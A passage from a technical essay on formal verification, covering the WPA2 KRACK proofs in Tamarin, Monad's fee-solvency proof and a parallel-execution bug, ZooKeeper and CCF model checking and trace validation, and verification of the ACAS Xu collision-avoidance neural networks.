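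- It ran each protocol in a straight line from the first message to the last. A device could not return to an earlier step when a message arrived twice.

The first repairs to WPA2 rested only on informal arguments, and some did not work. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) got around the official countermeasure. They made devices reinstall the group key by combining handshake messages with the messages a device exchanges when it leaves a power-saving mode. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected and called for a formal model of the standard.

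Cremers and colleagues built a model of WPA2 in Tamarin, a tool that tries to prove that a protocol has a given property or find an attack that violates it. Tamarin's attacker controls the whole network and can block, copy, change or invent messages. The model has seven kinds of state machine, covering the four-way handshake, the handshake that renews group keys, and sleep mode. Messages can repeat, and any number of devices can hold any number of sessions at once. The attacker can also learn some users' passwords, as if by watching them type.

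Tamarin models traditionally treat encryption as unbreakable, as Paulson recommends, but that assumption would have hidden the attack here. Cremers and colleagues therefore added a rule that an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce learns the key. A real attacker usually learns less, so a proof under this rule also covers weaker attackers.

Without the patches, the model reproduces KRACK and its variants. This is a useful check, because a model that missed a known attack would be poor evidence that no similar attacks exist. Cremers and colleagues then added two of the patches that Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed. A device must not reset the nonce of a key it is using, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. With these patches, the shared secret, the session key and the group key stay secret, and the four-way handshake authenticates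 both sides. Cremers and colleagues describe this as the first argument in any formalism that patched WPA2 meets its security requirements.

The added detail made the model too complex for Tamarin to prove any of the main properties directly, so the researchers divided the proof into about 70 lemmas. Many of them deal with loops. Tamarin reasons backwards. To prove that a device which sent message 2 must have received message 1, it looks for what could have happened just before the device sent message 2. Since the standard allows repeats, one possibility is that the device had just sent message 2, so Tamarin has to repeat the search and could continue forever. The researchers had to add a lemma stating that there is always a first time the device sends the message, which Tamarin can prove by induction. The 2005 model didn't have this problem because it had no loops.

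Tamarin takes about two hours to check the lemmas on a machine with eight processor cores and 30 GB of memory. It needs some human guidance for three of them. Two others, which state that the device and the access point never repeat a nonce when they encrypt, take nearly all of the time. Most of the effort probably went into turning a long and ambiguous standard into rules and finding the right lemmas.

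The model assumes that a session never runs the four-way handshake and the group-key handshake at the same time, because that is how the researchers read the standard. A device in the model stores only its latest group key, and the researchers neither proved nor disproved that an attacker can still make a device reinstall an older one. The model also leaves out side channels and mistakes in individual products, such as the Kr00k vulnerability, in which some Wi-Fi chips kept sending data after the device had disconnected. The standard does not permit this, so a proof about the standard could not have ruled it out.

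### Monad accepts transactions before it knows the balances

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called *nodes*, keep in identical copies. The nodes have to agree on which transactions come next (*consensus*) and work out what each transaction does (*execution*). Monad's nodes agree on a block of transactions first and execute it slightly later, which gives execution far more time. But this means consensus relies on old balances, currently from three blocks earlier.

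Every transaction has a *gas fee*. Suppose Alice had 12 MON, Monad's currency, three blocks ago and has since spent it all. Consensus still uses the old balance of 12 MON, so it accepts another transaction from her, but she cannot pay the gas fee when execution reaches that transaction.

Consensus cannot rely only on tracking what Alice sends, because she may have *delegated* her account. Delegation lets a *smart contract*, a program on the blockchain, spend from the account during somebody else's transaction. The only way to tell how much such a program will spend is to run it.

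Monad's designers dealt with this by setting aside 10 MON in each account for fees. The documentation, Monad's *reserve balance*, gives a rule for each side:

- *Consensus* accepts an account's waiting transactions only if their fees add up to no more than 10 MON, or no more than the last known balance if that is lower.
- *Execution* reverts a transaction, meaning that it cancels the transaction's effects but still charges the fee, if the amounts spent would take an account below its reserve.

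An exception lets people withdraw all their money. An account can go below the reserve if it is not delegated and has no other recent transactions waiting. Consensus then subtracts the amount withdrawn from the account's fee budget.

Category Labs, which develops Monad's software, calls the required property *fee solvency*, meaning that any transaction consensus accepts can pay at least its gas fee when it is executed. Category Labs' *Reserve Balance for Asynchronous Execution in EVM* states this more exactly as a theorem. If the consensus check accepts a list of transactions on top of a state *s*, and execution runs them one by one starting from *s*, none of them fails because the sender cannot cover the fee.

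The proof is by induction on the list. Without the exception, the idea is fairly simple. Let *r* be 10 MON or Alice's last known balance, whichever is lower, and let *f*₁ to *f*ₘ be the fees of her waiting transactions. Consensus has checked that

*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ ≤ *r*.

Execution ensures that only fees can reduce the reserve, so when Alice's *i*-th transaction comes up, she has at least *r* − (*f*₁ + … + *f*ᵢ₋₁). By the inequality, this is at least *f*ᵢ. If *r* is 10 and the fees are 4, 3 and 2, she has at least 3 MON left to pay the fee of 2.

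The property matters because, as of June 2026, a node that finds an unpayable fee stops executing the block, and if every node does so, the chain halts. A violation of a similar property halted another blockchain, Sui, in May 2026.

### Four weeks of proof and three design bugs

Category Labs began the proof when the design existed only as a text document, before any code was written. The Rocq proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, almost all of it human work because AI agents were still poor at Rocq. The company guesses that agents could now do over 95% of the work and cut the time to under one week.

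The work exposed a bug within a few weeks. In the original design, execution checked only the balance of the account that sent the transaction. Bob could send a transaction that calls Alice's delegated account, whose smart contract then gives all her money away. Bob's balance would pass the check. If Alice's transaction came next, she could not pay for it, even though consensus had accepted it on the assumption that her reserve was safe. The designers changed the rule to check every account whose balance changes, except smart contracts.

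A second mistake was in the exception. The design stopped accounts from emptying themselves if they had recently requested a delegation, but not if they had recently requested an end to one. A manual review found this before the proof did. The third mistake was in a proposed feature that would have let users choose their own reserve. If a user raised the reserve in block *n*, then for some blocks after *n* + *K*, where *K* is the delay between consensus and execution, consensus could accept a transaction that could not be paid for. The team found this one during formal verification too, before implementing the feature.

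The proof also showed where the design was stricter than necessary. Execution had applied the reserve to accounts that became smart contracts during a transaction, but such accounts are not expected to send transactions, so they need no money for fees. The team later devised a simpler design with definitions and proofs less than half as long, but has not adopted it, partly because the idea came after the audits for Monad's launch.

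Fee solvency does not guarantee a good payment system, since a blockchain that accepted no transactions would satisfy it. An internal review found that execution reverted some transactions unnecessarily, which the theorem permits. Category Labs says this would have been avoided by also proving that execution reverts a transaction only when some future fee would otherwise be at risk.

### How the code departed from the design

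After the proof, programmers wrote the two checks, in Rust for consensus and C++ for execution. A node on Monad's test network then crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee, which the theorem rules out.

The cause was in how Monad runs transactions in parallel. A node executes many transactions at once, before it knows how the earlier ones in the block will change the balances. For each transaction, the node records the values it relied on. When the earlier transactions have finished, the node compares those values with the real ones and reruns the transaction if they differ.

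This wastes work when the difference is harmless. A transaction that pays out 1 MON needs a balance of at least 1, so it doesn't matter whether the account holds 100 or 99. The programmers therefore added a feature that records only a minimum balance when that is enough. They were developing the reserve check at the same time in a separate copy of the code. That check also depends on the balance before the transaction, but nobody updated it to record that dependence properly.

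Suppose Alice's account is delegated and seems to hold 30 MON, and a transaction takes 15 from it. The reserve check passes because 15 MON would remain, which is more than her reserve of 10. The node records only that the transfer needs at least 15. But an earlier transaction in the block takes 12, so the real balance is 18. Since 18 is more than 15, the node accepts the result without running the transaction again and corrects the final balance to 3 MON. Alice is now 7 MON below her reserve. If consensus has already accepted another transaction from her with a fee of 4 MON, the node crashes when it reaches that transaction.

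Only one node crashed, because the bug appears only when the parallel steps happen in a particular order. The team fixed the bug long before Monad's main network opened. They blamed poor documentation of the new feature and later restructured the code so that other parts of the program could not use balances incorrectly.

None of this could happen in the model published in Category Labs' *Appendix*, which executes transactions one at a time and checks each against the actual balance. The team deliberately modelled what users see and left out the mechanisms that make the system fast. That was a reasonable choice for checking the design, and it is probably why the proof took only four weeks. KRACK, by contrast, exploited a rule that was in the Wi-Fi standard but missing from the handshake's model. A more detailed model of the design would have revealed KRACK, but catching the fault behind Monad's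 crash would have required evidence about the code, either from a proof or from *conformance checking*, which compares recorded runs of a program with what the model allows.

### What the team has proved about the code

Category Labs later proved that the C++ function for the reserve check is equivalent to the check in the model, and says this proof would have caught the bug. The proof uses BRiCk, a framework that copies the structure of a C++ program into Rocq almost unchanged, which makes its translation easier to trust than one like hax's. BRiCk has a rule for each kind of C++ statement that gives what must be true before the statement runs so that a given result holds afterwards. The software combines these rules automatically, while a person or an AI agent supplies the harder ideas, such as a fact that stays true throughout a loop.

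Proofs at this level can reveal faults that are invisible in a design. Another Monad function treated two neighbouring 32-byte arrays as one 64-byte input. It gave the next function the address of the first array and relied on that function to read on into the second. C++ does not allow a program to reach one array by reading past the end of another, even when the two are adjacent in memory, and the compiler may assume that this never happens.

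Category Labs demonstrated the danger with a small program. It stores 123 at the start of the second array, writes zeros to the first array and one place past its end, and then returns the value at the start of the second array. The memory there contains 0, but the compiled program returned 123 because the compiler, GCC, had assumed that writing to the first array could not change the second. GCC gave no warning.

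The chain from theorem to running blockchain still has gaps:

- *Seven assumptions about execution.* The proof treats the core of execution as a black box and assumes seven properties, mainly about how transactions can change balances and delegations. Category Labs plans to prove them from a fuller model.
- *The Rust code for consensus.* Nobody has verified it yet, because the team still needs a suitable formal account of Rust. The theorem applies only to lists that pass the consensus check. If the Rust code accepts a list that the check in the model would reject, the theorem gives no protection, however correct the C++ is.
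- *Parallel execution.* The team proved that an earlier version of the main function gives the same results as running transactions in order. It simplified the code for that proof, which does not account for changes made since February 2025.

Before Monad launched, Runtime Verification, an outside company that audits blockchain software, spent five weeks comparing Monad's code, specifications, formal models and tests. An appendix to its report goes through the main theorem of the reserve-balance proof and its assumptions. Judging by their names, two of the assumptions concern what happens to the sender's balance and to other people's balances when execution reverts a transaction.

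### An AI reviewer with and without the specification

In June 2026 Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty C++ code and the design document to test whether it could find the bug behind the crash. The model missed the bug in repeated attempts, and the only fault it reported in the C++ did not exist.

The team then gave Claude the formal Rocq specification of the C++ function and asked for a proof sketch. Claude sketched a proof that the faulty code was correct. When the team asked in the same conversation for a counterexample to the specification, Claude found the bug.

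Category Labs ran similar trials on other bugs, some with older models. A dash means that it reported no such trial.

| Bug | Model and date (2026) | Ordinary review | With a specification or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve check looks only at the sender | Claude Opus 4.8, June | Missed | – |
| User-chosen reserve takes effect wrongly | GPT-5.2, January | – | Found, when asked for a counterexample |
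| Same | GPT-5.4, March | Found | – |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.6, March | Missed | Found while attempting a proof |
| Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro, March | Missed | Found after reading an older proof |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.8, June | Found | – |
| Reserve check in C++ does not record its balance | Claude Opus 4.8, June | Missed | Found, when asked for a counterexample |
| C++ code reads past the end of an array | Claude Opus 4.8, June | Missed | – |

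In every trial with a specification or proof, the AI model eventually found the bug, while ordinary review missed it in five of seven trials. But the trials were few and covered only four bugs, and Category Labs says the sample is too small for definite conclusions. The company is also reporting on its own software and methods, in an article that invites verification engineers to apply for jobs. Newer models may have learned about the user-chosen reserve from earlier conversations or published proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found that bug without a specification or proof.

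The trial on the C++ code also changed more than one thing at once. The specification directed Claude to a single function, which the team already knew was faulty, and the team asked for a counterexample after an attempt had failed. Category Labs does not report asking for a counterexample with only the informal design document, so the request may have helped as much as the specification did.

The company now writes the theorem first, asks an agent for counterexamples, corrects the design and asks again, and only then attempts a proof. In its experience, agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample at once when asked for one. An engineer can check a counterexample by following its steps, whichever model produced it. If the agent finds none, the engineer has learned little and still needs the proof.

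## ZooKeeper: choosing how much detail to model-check

The crash in Monad came from parallel execution, which Category Labs had left out of its model. Engineers who use a model checker make similar choices about detail, and they can measure how much each added detail enlarges the search because the tool counts the states it visits. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024), Ouyang, Huang and colleagues did this for ZooKeeper, a service in which other distributed systems store critical data about themselves.

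ZooKeeper keeps a copy of its data on each of several servers. One server, the *leader*, puts all changes, called transactions, into a single order, and the *followers* copy them into their own logs. A transaction is *committed* once a majority of servers have logged it, and no crash should undo it after that. In the four phases of ZooKeeper's protocol, Zab, the servers elect a leader (Election), agree on an *epoch* number for the new period of leadership (Discovery), bring the followers' logs into line with the leader's (Synchronization), and then handle new transactions (Broadcast).

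### Exploring states within limits

TLA+ is a specification language for systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ model has variables, whose values together make up the state. It also has a set of starting states and a set of *actions*. Each action has a condition for when it can happen and a rule for how it changes the variables. For example, a crash can happen to any running server.

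The model checker TLC begins with the starting states, applies every possible action to each, keeps the new states it reaches, and repeats. It tests every state against a list of invariants. One ZooKeeper invariant is that if two servers take part in the same epoch, one server's log must be the beginning of the other's. When a state breaks an invariant, TLC prints the steps that led to it. Ouyang and colleagues had TLC explore all states one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on, so the first violation it finds is one of those reachable in the fewest steps.

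Clients can always send another transaction, so the search would never end without limits. Ouyang and colleagues allowed three servers and up to four transactions, three crashes and three network partitions (periods when some servers cannot reach others). If TLC finishes without finding a violation, no sequence of actions in the model breaks an invariant within those limits. The model could still break one with five servers or a fourth crash. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write TLA+ proofs, points out that a deductive proof can cover cases beyond such limits.

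Other checks limit the number of steps. Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, checked the logic that switches a self-driving car to backup systems when a component fails. They covered 1,806 single failures and pairs of failures in about 30 hours on 40 processor cores, but followed each for only 70 steps of 10 milliseconds, or the first 0.7 seconds of operation. They chose this limit because the system starts up in 15 steps and should settle soon after each failure, but they acknowledge that an error could occur later.

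### One step in the model, three in the code

At the start of the Synchronization phase, the leader sends each follower a NEWLEADER message. Under Zab, the follower must then update its epoch and accept the leader's log in one indivisible step. ZooKeeper's official TLA+ model combines this step and the reply to the leader into a single action. The Java code uses three steps, first saving the new epoch, then passing the missing transactions to another thread that writes them to disk, and then replying.

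A follower can crash between these steps, with the following result:

1. The follower saves the new epoch number and crashes before it saves the missing transactions.
2. After more crashes, the servers hold another election. They prefer the candidate with the highest epoch, so this follower can win with an outdated log.
3. The other servers delete committed transactions to match their new leader.

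TLC cannot find this bug in the official model, because no state in that model has the new epoch with the old log. A second thread causes a different bug, in which a follower can reply before its transactions are on disk. The leader may then let clients read data that most servers have not saved. If the servers all crash, data that clients have already read can be lost.

Splitting actions makes state explosion worse. Three servers that each do a job in one step have 2³ = 8 combined states, and splitting the job into three steps raises that to 4³ = 64. Even without this detail, TLC could not finish checking the official model in ten days with three servers and up to three each of transactions, crashes and partitions.

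### Mixing levels of detail

Ouyang and colleagues wrote each phase at several levels of detail, then combined these versions, using fine detail where they suspected bugs and less elsewhere. To study how servers copy transactions, they merged the eight actions for Election and Discovery into a single action that picks a leader and a majority of servers and moves them straight to Synchronization.

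Simplifying a phase safely requires keeping everything that can affect the phases still modeled in detail. This includes every variable that their actions depend on, directly or through other variables; every variable through which the phases affect each other; and every change to these variables. For example, the merged action for Election can drop a server's current vote, which matters only within that phase, but it has to keep whether the server becomes leader or follower, because that matters later.

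Let *S* be the fully detailed model, *S′* the mixed one and *M* the detailed phase under study. Write *T*(*S*)|*M* for the runs of *S* with everything irrelevant to *M* removed. The theorem states that if the simplification follows these rules, then

*T*(*S*)|*M* = *T*(*S′*)|*M*.

The paper only sketches the proof, and it isn't obvious that the merged election action meets the conditions. In the official model, servers enter Synchronization one at a time, so one can be ahead of another, but the merged action moves them all at once. Checking the merged model might therefore miss a bug that requires one server to be ahead at that point. The theorem also compares two models and does not show that either one matches the Java code.

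The researchers measured how much computation model checking took for ZooKeeper 3.7.0, with three servers and at most two transactions, two crashes and two partitions. TLC stopped at the first violation or after 24 hours.

| Election and Discovery | Follower's update | Threads modelled | Distinct states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight actions | One step | No | 2,271,335,268 | 24 hours | Unfinished, no violation |
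| One action | One step | No | 17,586,953 | 12 min 20 s | Finished, no violation |
| One action | Separate steps | No | 2,237,960 | 1 min 15 s | Violation |
| One action | Separate steps | Yes | 77,179 | 11 s | Violation |
| Eight actions | Separate steps | Yes | 967,810,552 | 8 h 32 min | Violation |

The second row shows no violations, even though the software could lose data. TLC had checked every state within the limits, but none represented a follower halfway through its update. When the researchers split the update and let TLC run to the end, the number of states rose by only 38%, to about 24 million, and TLC recorded 1,404 violations. In the model that included the threads, merging the election actions cut the time to the first violation from over eight hours to 11 seconds.

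So the amount of detail mattered less than which parts of the system were modeled in detail. In the unmerged models, TLC spent most of its time on the election, which is complicated and was not what the researchers wanted to check.

### Six bugs and four failed repairs

The mixed models exposed six serious bugs in the newer version 3.9.1 when run with the larger limits. The numbers in the first column come from ZooKeeper's issue tracker.

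| Bug | What happens | Detail needed | Distinct states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4643 | Servers delete committed data | Separate steps | 208,018 | 17 s |
| 4646 | Data disappears after a client has read it | Steps and threads | 2,880,498 | 109 s |
| 4712 | A follower keeps transactions it should not have | Steps and threads | 73,293 | 11 s |
| 3023 | A follower fails to catch up | Steps and threads | 78,892 | 11 s |
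| 4685 | The leader fails to recognise a reply, and the servers stop synchronising | Steps and threads | 67,418 | 10 s |
| 4394 | An error in a follower ends its recovery | None beyond the official model | 14,264 | 9 s |

Developers already knew about bugs 3023 and 4394, but the other four were new. Each bug takes at least 12 steps to trigger, and some take 21, so ordinary tests would rarely reach them. One person who knew both TLA+ and ZooKeeper's code spent between 8 and 40 hours on each new model.

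Most of the bugs came from performance improvements that developers had been making since 2017, and earlier repairs had sometimes created new bugs. Ouyang and colleagues modelled four proposed repairs, and TLC found a violation in each within five minutes. They then changed the protocol so that a follower no longer has to update its log and epoch in one indivisible step, but must save the log first. If the follower crashes between the two updates, it has the new transactions and the old epoch, so it cannot win an election with an epoch whose data it lacks. The revised protocol passed the check, and ZooKeeper's developers merged the corresponding code.

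### Replaying the model on real servers

To compare the models with the Java code, the researchers built a conformance checker. It generates random runs of the model for a set time, such as 30 minutes, and makes real ZooKeeper servers repeat them. Someone first has to specify where each action in the model begins and ends in the code. A coordinator then holds back the servers' threads, releases them in the order given by the model's run, and injects crashes. The checker reports a discrepancy if a variable has different values in the model and the code, or if an expected action does not happen within 50 seconds.

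This exposed wrong message types, conditions and assignments in the models. The researchers also replayed each violation TLC found to confirm that the real servers failed in the same way. Violations confirmed this way are bugs in the code, even if the model has other errors.

A clean replay is weaker evidence. The model's properties carry over to the code if the code refines the model, meaning that everything the code can do, the model can also do (*B*(code) ⊆ *B*(model)). Replay tests the opposite direction by checking whether the code can reproduce a sample of the model's runs. The coordinator also lets each action finish before it starts another, so if the model treats the follower's update as one action, the replay never interrupts it. The official model, with one correction, passed this conformance check even though it omitted the states behind five of the six bugs. Ouyang and colleagues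 call their conformance checking "unsound" for this reason.

### Checking recorded runs at Microsoft

*Trace validation* works in the other direction, from recorded runs of the code to the model. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of trace validation on CCF, a Microsoft platform for cloud applications that have to remain trustworthy even if the people running the servers are not. CCF's protocol for agreeing on transactions evolved from Raft, a published protocol that, like Zab, has a leader and followers.

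The team added 15 logging statements to the C++ code and ran its existing tests. For each recorded run, or *trace*, TLC tries to follow the log through the model, taking only actions that match the next line. The log omits some events, such as lost messages, so several sequences of states may fit it. The run passes if the model allows at least one of them. Because TLC needs to find only one such sequence, the team had it follow one possibility to the end before trying others. This cut the time to check a trace against one of their models from about an hour to less than a second.

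Sometimes the code does in one step what the model does in two. A CCF server can learn that a new leader has taken over and process that leader's message in one step, while the model had a separate action for each. The team combined the two actions when checking traces so that this harmless difference did not count as an error.

Trace validation and exploration of the model together exposed one of the six bugs they report. The leader keeps a number for each follower, recording how far their logs are known to match. The traces showed that a negative reply from a follower could lower this number in the code, but not in the model. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code, and TLC then found a run of 34 states that broke one of the main safety properties. The engineers turned this run into an ordinary test, which confirmed that real servers could treat transactions as committed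 too early.

Another bug could make a follower delete committed entries. It had already occurred in the team's tests, but the tests did not check for it. The engineers found it when they investigated why the trace did not fit the model.

They found the first bug before they had trace validation, after 48 hours of exhaustive checking on a 128-core machine. When CCF replaces some of its servers, a new leader needs a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one. The code instead required a majority of the two groups combined. Suppose the old group is {1, 2, 3} and the new group is {3, 4, 5}. Server 1, which has not heard about the change, can win with votes from 1 and 2 while server 4 wins with votes from 3, 4 and 5, so the system has two leaders at once. Operators had never triggered the bug because they added or removed one server at a time, which makes the two majorities overlap.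 A model check limited to one such change would have missed it too.

Exhaustive checking later became too slow to run after every code change unless the team set very tight limits, so they switched to *simulation*, in which TLC follows random runs until its time is up. They made failures less likely than other actions so that the runs would get further. Simulation found bugs quickly, but a simulation that finds no bugs has not covered every state within its limits.

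### Why MongoDB gave up on its traces

In *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) tried to check traces from the MongoDB database server against a model but abandoned the project after ten weeks of engineering work. They checked traces from five of their 423 handwritten tests and from one randomised test. Only one of the five handwritten tests produced traces that fitted the model.

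Recording the traces was the hardest part. Each log line had to show a server's state after a change but before any other server could see the change. Each server runs many threads, which use locks to avoid changing the same data at the same time. To read all of that state, the logging code sometimes had to take locks in an order that could leave threads waiting for each other forever. Working around this took about a month.

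The model was also much simpler than the server. The engineers had written it to explain and check a design, so elections happened instantly, there was never more than one leader, and every server knew a single election number. In the real system, two leaders can exist briefly and servers learn the number at different times. For each mismatch, the team could fix the code, avoid the behaviour in tests, add detail to the model, or edit the recorded trace to fit the model. They worried that editing traces could hide a real bug.

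A limited set of changes to add detail to the model increased the number of states about ninefold, from 42,034 to 371,368, and the checking time 420-fold, from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. Matching the running system completely would have required even more detail.

A known bug stopped the checking of one trace after four steps, leaving 2,683 steps unchecked. The method had worked in one sense, since the team would have considered the bug an important find if they had not already known about it. But they would have had to avoid or repair every such mismatch to check the rest of the trace.

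Howard and colleagues attribute some of MongoDB's trouble to technique. They think Davis and colleagues should have let TLC work out values missing from the log and combined actions to match the code's steps. Davis and colleagues also concluded that they should have logged less and filled in the gaps afterwards. But CCF was an easier case. Its agreement code has about 2,200 lines, while MongoDB's replication protocol has tens of thousands. The CCF team already had a test program that ran the servers in a fixed order with one shared clock, so the extra logging took about a day. They still spent two engineer-months getting most of the traces to fit the specification, including work on TLC itself.

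MongoDB had more success with a smaller component, about 1,000 lines of C++ that merge conflicting edits to a list. The engineers copied its logic into TLA+, had TLC list every case in which three clients each make one edit to a three-element list, and turned the cases into 4,913 tests. These tests covered all 86 branches of the merging code, compared with 18 for the handwritten tests and 79 for about eight million random ones. TLC also exposed a merge that never finished, a bug they had unknowingly copied from the C++ code.

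The whole project took one engineer a month. It worked because the component is small and its output depends only on its input, so the team could run every case within the limits. A database server's output also depends on timing that a test cannot easily control, so engineers can only sample its behavior.

### Runs that nobody recorded

When a trace does not fit the model, at least one of the code, the model and the logging is wrong, and an engineer has to find out which. A trace that fits is evidence only about that run. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) acknowledges that the method gives no formal guarantee of correctness, even with an extensively verified model. For example, traces of Monad's code would have matched the design unless they included the order of steps that caused the crash.

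A match can also be weak evidence, since a model that allowed every behaviour would accept every trace. Missing information also makes a trace easier to match, because TLC accepts the trace if any values for the missing variables make it fit, even if the program had different values. For example, CCF's traces record how many entries a server's log contains but not the entries themselves, so a server with the right number of entries but the wrong contents could pass unless some other recorded value revealed the error.

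The tests may make the same simplification as the model. CCF's test program originally used a crude stand-in for the code that adds and removes servers, and the model simplified that code in the same way. Traces from those tests could not show how a real server retires. When the team made both the test program and the model more realistic, they found through simulation that a retiring server could stop responding too early and leave the network permanently stuck.

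CCF's traces come from test builds, since the team removes the logging from the version customers run. Some projects also check systems in use with a *runtime monitor*, which tests whether a system's behaviour still fits its model. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) cites a near-real-time monitor for the network operating system ONOS. A monitor covers situations no tester thought of, but it can report a violation only after it has happened.

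## ACAS Xu: the cost of verifying a neural network

A model checker can visit the states of ZooKeeper's model one at a time, but neural networks often take continuous inputs, such as distance and speed, so a verifier has to reason about whole ranges of inputs at once. Networks are easier than other software in one respect, because a trained network is already a mathematical formula. Apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, there is no risk that a handwritten model describes it wrongly.

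Researchers have tested many verification methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells a drone whether to turn when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. The table is over 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for the certified computers that aircraft carry. Researchers therefore trained neural networks, as an early prototype, to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

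### Forty-five networks with 300 units each

ACAS Xu uses seven pieces of information. Two of them select a network: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which the designers reduced to nine values. That makes 5 × 9 = 45 networks. The other five are the inputs to the chosen network: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

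Each network has six layers of 50 units between its inputs and outputs. A unit adds up the values from the previous layer, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and adds a constant. If the result is *z*, the unit passes on

relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

This is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It is active when *z* is positive, and otherwise it outputs 0.

If someone knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard software could quickly find the largest and smallest outputs over a range of inputs. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns. Many cannot occur for any input, but finding which is part of the problem.

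### Why no known method is always fast

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network produce an output in another given range. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network once, but finding one that works can be as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

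A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. To turn a clause into part of a network, let 1 mean true and 0 mean false, so that "not *c*" becomes 1 − *c*. If the three terms of the clause have the values *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the network computes

*y* = 1 − relu(1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)).

If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* is 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and *y* is 0. The network adds up the *y* values of all *n* clauses. The total can reach *n* only if some choice of values for the letters makes every clause true. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach *n* could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

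This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier than networks built from puzzles.

### How Reluplex searched the patterns

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, looks for an input that violates a property. If no such input exists, the property holds. The program extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints, roughly as follows:

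1. Treat the value entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, and ignore the connection between them for now.
2. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
3. Pick a ReLU whose two values do not match, and change one of them so that they do. This may break another constraint, so go back to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem in two. Assume in one half that the unit is active and in the other that it is inactive.

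Reluplex narrows the range of each variable as it runs. A unit whose input can only be positive is always active, so it never needs a split. Katz and colleagues found that they often needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours for each. The best of the five answered three questions. Reluplex answered all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. They then tried ten more demanding properties, including these:

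| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
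| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Proving the first property took over two and a half hours per network on average. The proofs needed about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

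The two properties were violated for different reasons. In the last row, the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to approximate. Simulations had already shown this mismatch, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. That specification did not match what the designers wanted, much as in Smith's factoring example.

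### What interval bounds miss

Reluplex would be a complete verifier for ReLU networks if its arithmetic were exact. Faster methods give up completeness, as a network with one input and two ReLUs shows:

*y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, computes a lower and an upper bound on the value at each step. Since *x* lies in [−1, 1], relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*) each lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. This result is sound, because *y* never leaves that interval, but the upper bound of 2 is too high to prove that *y* is at most 1.5.

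The property still holds. Only one of the two units can be active at a time, so *y* lies in [0, 1]. It could reach 2 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once, which interval bounds allow because they do not record that both units depend on the same *x*. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe the same trade-off in tools that check ordinary programs. These tools consider more behaviours than the program has, so their proofs are sound, but they also raise false alarms. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls these errors "stupid mistakes" but says the approach works well in practice.

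Splitting the range at *x* = 0 repairs the proof:

- If *x* is in [−1, 0], then relu(*x*) is 0 and relu(−*x*) is in [0, 1], so *y* is in [0, 1].
- If *x* is in [0, 1], then relu(*x*) is in [0, 1] and relu(−*x*) is 0, so *y* is again in [0, 1].

Both halves stay below 1.5, so the property holds for the whole range.

A better method bounds each unit with a straight line instead of a number. If *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, then

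relu(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*).

In the example, this gives relu(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and relu(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, the exact maximum, without any splitting. The bounds are still loose in the middle, where each allows a value of 0.5 at *x* = 0 although the unit outputs 0. Such errors can build up in a network with many layers.

The strongest verifiers carry linear bounds of this kind from layer to layer, which is known as *bound propagation*, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The combination is *branch and bound*:

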